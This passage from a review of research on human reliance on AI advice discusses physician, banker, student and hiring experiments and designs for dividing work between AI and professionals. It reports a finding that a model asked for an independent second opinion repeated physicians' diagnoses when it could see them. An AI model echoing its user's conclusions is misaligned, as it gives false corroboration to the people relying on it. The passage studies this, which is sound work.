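A trial with physicians gives less support to having professionals decide before they see the AI's answer. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 US physicians diagnose written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration. The model gave its own analysis, then compared it with the physician's and criticized both. One group saw the model's analysis before answering, and the other answered first and could then revise.

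Physicians who saw the AI's analysis before answering scored 85%. Those who answered first and then saw the analysis scored 82%, up from 75% on their initial answers. The three-point difference could be due to chance, and the trial was designed to detect only differences of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the group that saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

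The AI alone scored 87%, so anything that moved physicians toward its answers would usually have helped. The trial therefore doesn't show which order makes physicians better at rejecting wrong advice. Among those who answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the AI's analysis. Answering first also didn't stop the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study from giving up right answers.

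Everett and colleagues found that a language model asked for a second opinion was more likely to repeat the physician's diagnoses when it could see them, even though it had been told to analyze each case independently. In a sample of cases, the model's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the model hadn't seen a physician's answers, the figure was 3%. Agreement from a model that has copied the physician's ideas is very weak evidence that they are right. A hospital could avoid this by having the software produce its answer first and hiding it until the physician has entered one.

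Everett and colleagues found a larger gain than Goh and colleagues did. They credit their collaborative design, since both trials used the same cases and the model alone did about equally well in each. But physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial also had to paste each full case into the model. Physicians who can use a model however they like may leave out important facts, so this requirement could explain part of the gain.

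### Training people to question AI

Courses on AI usually teach people how models work, how to write good instructions and why they should check the answers. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) tested such teaching on students who used a language model for a science task. The software suggested prompts (instructions for the model), some of which were too vague to get a good answer. Students who had taken the lesson accepted 51.5% of the vague prompts, compared with 79.2% for students who hadn't. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other students.

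The lesson clearly made students more active, but there is weaker evidence that it made them more discriminating. They accepted fewer prompts overall, but the analysis couldn't establish that the drop was larger for vague prompts than for good ones. The paper also concludes that trained students judged the model's answers more accurately, based on the finding that good prompts improved their judgments more than other students'. That could happen even if trained students did no better on answers to vague prompts.

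Trained professionals can still follow bad advice, as the physicians in Pakistan did after their 20-hour course. Both groups in that trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much the training helped.

### Practice with the AI's right and wrong answers

General lessons can't teach a radiologist which of a particular program's marks are wrong. To learn this, the radiologist could practice on old cases with known outcomes, deciding each one with the AI and then checking both their own decision and the AI's against the outcome. Berger and colleagues' comparison of studies with and without feedback gives some reason to think such practice could help.

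The choice of practice cases matters, because a run of correct suggestions, like the ten that opened Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, can build too much trust. Such a run can happen by accident with a good AI. If an AI is right 90% of the time, a random set of 20 practice cases has a 12% chance of containing no errors at all:

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

A trainee would need about 100 cases to see ten errors. A hospital could add errors to save time, but it would have to tell trainees the true error rate, or they would trust the AI too little.

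Feedback should also cover what the trainee would have decided alone. Someone who sees only the AI's mistakes may forget that their own error rate is higher, as the people who bet against Dietvorst and colleagues' model seem to have done. The trainee could answer each practice case before and after seeing the AI's advice, then count how often they kept a wrong answer when the AI was right and how often they gave up a right answer when it was wrong.

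### Telling people where the system fails

A quicker alternative is to tell professionals about the AI's known weaknesses. In the earlier example of software that makes most of its mistakes when the patient moves, accepting all 100 marks gives 80 right decisions. A radiologist who knows about the weakness could accept the marks on the 80 sharp scans and reject those on the 20 blurred ones. She would then be right on 75 of the sharp scans and 15 of the blurred ones, or 90 in total, without any new evidence about individual patients.

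Cabrera and colleagues tested descriptions of this kind in experiments that included bird photographs and hotel reviews. They found that the descriptions could improve accuracy by helping people spot the AI's failures and rely on it more where it was more accurate. This improves discrimination, because people trust some answers more and others less.

Before anyone can describe an AI's weaknesses, someone has to find them by comparing many of its answers with known outcomes. An update can also remove a weakness or create a new one. If an update fixes the AI's problem with blurred scans, a radiologist who still rejects its marks on those scans will be rejecting mostly good advice. Descriptions of weaknesses therefore need a version number, and someone has to retest them after each update.

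### Letting people change the AI's answer

People may accept an algorithm more readily if they can adjust its output. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet report that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) reduced algorithm aversion by giving people some control over the result. However, the adjustments people make are not necessarily good.

Limiting how far people can adjust a model's forecasts can keep the harm from bad adjustments small. When Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to predict students' percentile ranks, the model was off by about 23 percentiles on average and the participants by about 27. If people could move each of the model's forecasts by at most 2 percentiles, the average error couldn't exceed about 25, even if they moved every forecast in the wrong direction. That would still be more accurate than their own forecasts. But someone who knew that a student had been seriously ill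 couldn't make the large correction this called for.

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a German field experiment in which 27 experienced bankers advised on whether to invest in personal loans whose outcomes the researchers already knew. Each banker assessed ten loans, then saw an AI's rating of the risk and made a final recommendation. The AI had learned from about a million earlier loans and predicted defaults correctly 73% of the time.

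After seeing the AI's ratings, the bankers agreed with its investment advice in 70% of cases. Their final recommendations were right about 3 percentage points less often than the AI's, a difference that could be due to chance. These two figures imply that the bankers were right in roughly 45% of the cases where they and the AI still disagreed. Giving them the final say therefore had no clear effect on accuracy, though with only 27 bankers the experiment could have missed a modest one.

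### A banker's name on the advice

The bankers' involvement had a much larger effect on customers. In the fall of 2021, Yang and colleagues gave 130 customers at two branches advice on ten of the loans. Each customer had €100 to invest per loan, and a lottery decided who would be paid according to their choices. Some customers received the AI's advice. Others received the bankers' most common advice after seeing the AI's ratings, and some of these customers were told only that it came from a banker.

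Customers who knew that a banker had worked with the AI followed the advice 15.5 percentage points more often than those advised by the AI alone. On the four loans where both groups received identical advice, customers followed it 79.2% of the time when a banker was involved and 68.3% of the time when the AI advised alone. The effect was strongest for risky loans. Customers followed the joint advice about as often as advice labeled as a banker's, so they probably weren't responding to the combination of banker and AI. An online experiment with 100 people, who all received the same advice and accuracy figures, suggested that a banker's involvement made people more comfortable relying on the advice.

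This is a change in acceptance, with no sign of better discrimination. It helped customers because the advice was right on seven of the ten loans. Suppose customers follow both right and wrong advice 15.5 points more often. With advice that is right 70% of the time, their share of right decisions changes by

$$15.5 \times (0.7 - 0.3) = 6.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

It would fall by 3.1 points if the advice were right only 40% of the time. Yang and colleagues also warn that involving a human could harm customers when the AI is unreliable.

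They estimate that customers' final payoffs were about 45% higher with the joint advice. The estimate uses the logarithm of the payoff, which gives a lot of weight to avoiding payoffs near zero, so customers did not necessarily earn 45% more money on average.

A company could use this effect to win trust that its AI hasn't earned. The customer sees the same reassuring name whether or not the banker examined the advice before signing it. The signature is useful evidence only if the banker would have caught at least some of the bad recommendations.

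### Advice that allows for the user

Designers can adapt the AI's advice to people's behavior instead of trying to change that behavior. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) built a system that aims to advise only when advice is likely to help the user. In a large experiment, people made better decisions with this system than with advice on every case, and responded more positively to the advice they got.

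McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, worked out a rule for choosing what to recommend. Only the decisions that a recommendation changes matter, so when all mistakes are equally bad, its value is

$$\text{gain} = \text{wrong decisions it corrects} - \text{right decisions it spoils}$$

This can favor advice that would do worse if people followed it blindly. Suppose a hiring manager knows which job each applicant wants, while an algorithm knows only their personality type. The manager hires all engineers, who are always good, and ignores advice about them. Without advice, the manager also hires sales applicants and rejects communications applicants, but follows any advice about these two groups. Five applicants share a personality type, and the algorithm must give the same advice about all of them:

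| Applicants | Without advice | Advice to hire | Advice to reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 good engineers | hires both | hires both | hires both |
| 2 bad sales applicants | hires both | hires both | rejects both |
| 1 good communications applicant | rejects | hires | rejects |
| Right decisions | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Three of the five are good, so an algorithm deciding alone should hire them. But "reject" is better advice for this manager, because it corrects two mistakes instead of one.

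McLaughlin and Spiess tested the idea on 1,083 online participants, who each made 25 hiring decisions of this kind:

| Advice | Right decisions | Advice overridden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | |
| The algorithm's best decision on its own | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| The best decision for non-engineers | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| The algorithm's best decision, or no advice where the person should know better | 78.8% | 23.5% |
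| The best decision for non-engineers, or no advice where the person should know better | 80.1% | 28.2% |

The best algorithm alone would have been right 76% of the time, so three of the four designs did better than either the person or the algorithm alone. People overrode the most successful advice more often than they overrode ordinary predictions. A manager who chose the design whose advice employees accepted most often would have picked the worst of the four.

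The participants knew how the algorithm chose its advice, and the researchers knew exactly which applicants were good. In practice, designers have to estimate where people make mistakes. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest training the algorithm on the mistakes people make without help. This assumes that people follow advice more often in the cases they handle badly.

The design also depends on people overriding the advice sensibly, and the advice becomes harmful if they stop. If a new manager trusted the algorithm enough to follow "reject" for the engineers too, only two of the five decisions would be right.

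### Advice that people will follow

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet propose that algorithms account for how likely people are to follow each recommendation. This matters most when a decision has several steps. Suppose one treatment plan cures 95% of patients if the doctor follows it throughout, but only 20% if the doctor returns to the usual treatment halfway. Another cures 80% if followed and 70% if abandoned. If the doctor is equally likely to follow or abandon whichever plan is recommended, the first cures 57.5% of patients and the second 75%. The algorithm should recommend the first plan only if the doctor is at least 77% likely to follow it.

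In Alibaba's warehouses, Sun and colleagues changed the recommended box size for orders where workers were more than 50% likely to overrule the algorithm. According to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, this cut overrides by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. The faster packing suggests that the new recommendations were more useful as well as more acceptable to workers. The result doesn't show whether workers became better at judging which recommendations to reject.

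A designer could personalize the advice by estimating these chances for each doctor or manager. That requires many past decisions by the same person, and this requirement was already a problem with the bail judges. People also change as they gain experience or hear about a colleague's mistake, so old estimates may no longer be accurate.

It is also an ethical problem if the software recommends the second-best treatment because it predicts that the doctor won't follow the best one. A doctor who reads "recommended treatment" will probably assume it is the best one for the patient, and so can't weigh the two fairly. A hospital could show both plans and explain that one depends more on being followed throughout.

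### Dividing the work between AI and radiologists

Another approach is to have people and AI work on the same decision less often. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) describes a proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and the physician Eric Topol of Scripps Research. They argue that radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves, and suggest three ways to divide the work:

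- **AI first:** The AI does the early work, such as summarizing the patient's records, and the radiologist interprets the scan.
- **Doctor first:** The radiologist reads the scan, and the AI drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- **Separate cases:** The AI handles some scans alone, radiologists handle others alone, and they share the rest.

Rajpurkar and Topol expect hospitals to mix these arrangements. A trauma center might have AI read chest X-rays first overnight, but have doctors read them first when teaching trainees. Agarwal and colleagues' calculations assigned most cases to either the AI or a radiologist alone, which offers some support for dividing cases between them.

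Whoever receives the AI's work still has to decide whether to trust it. The AI's summary of a patient's records may leave out an old cancer, and the radiologist can find the omission only by reading the records. The radiologist also has to check any report the AI drafts.

Separating cases has the same difficulty. If a hospital let the software from the earlier cancer example clear the 892 scans it left unmarked, radiologists would have far less to read. But they would still have to judge the 108 marked scans, and no radiologist would see the scan with the cancer the software missed.

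Even so, separating cases helps because it moves part of the decision from a radiologist, who has a few minutes and one patient, to the hospital, which can test the software on thousands of old scans before deciding which kinds of scan it may clear. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), which argues against fully autonomous medical AI, reports that a chest X-ray system called ChestLink has a sensitivity of 99.9%, meaning that it would miss about one in 1,000 abnormal X-rays. To know whether it saves much work, a hospital would also need to know how many healthy X-rays the system clears.

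Rajpurkar and Topol want hospitals to run pilot programs that measure accuracy, efficiency, radiologists' satisfaction and patient outcomes. They also suggest that independent bodies certify AI systems for clinical use, because approval by the US Food and Drug Administration doesn't cover how a system fits into a hospital's daily work.

Longer pilots could also show whether any improvement lasts. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes, the hiring experiment 12, the customers' part of the investment experiment 17 and the physicians' trial up to an hour. None of their papers reported whether the gains continued after the session. Raees and Papangelis find that researchers have rarely studied how reliance develops over time. The benefit of forced deliberation could easily wear off if busy professionals learn to type any first answer just to see the AI's. Practice with feedback might instead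 help little in the first hour and more after several hundred cases.
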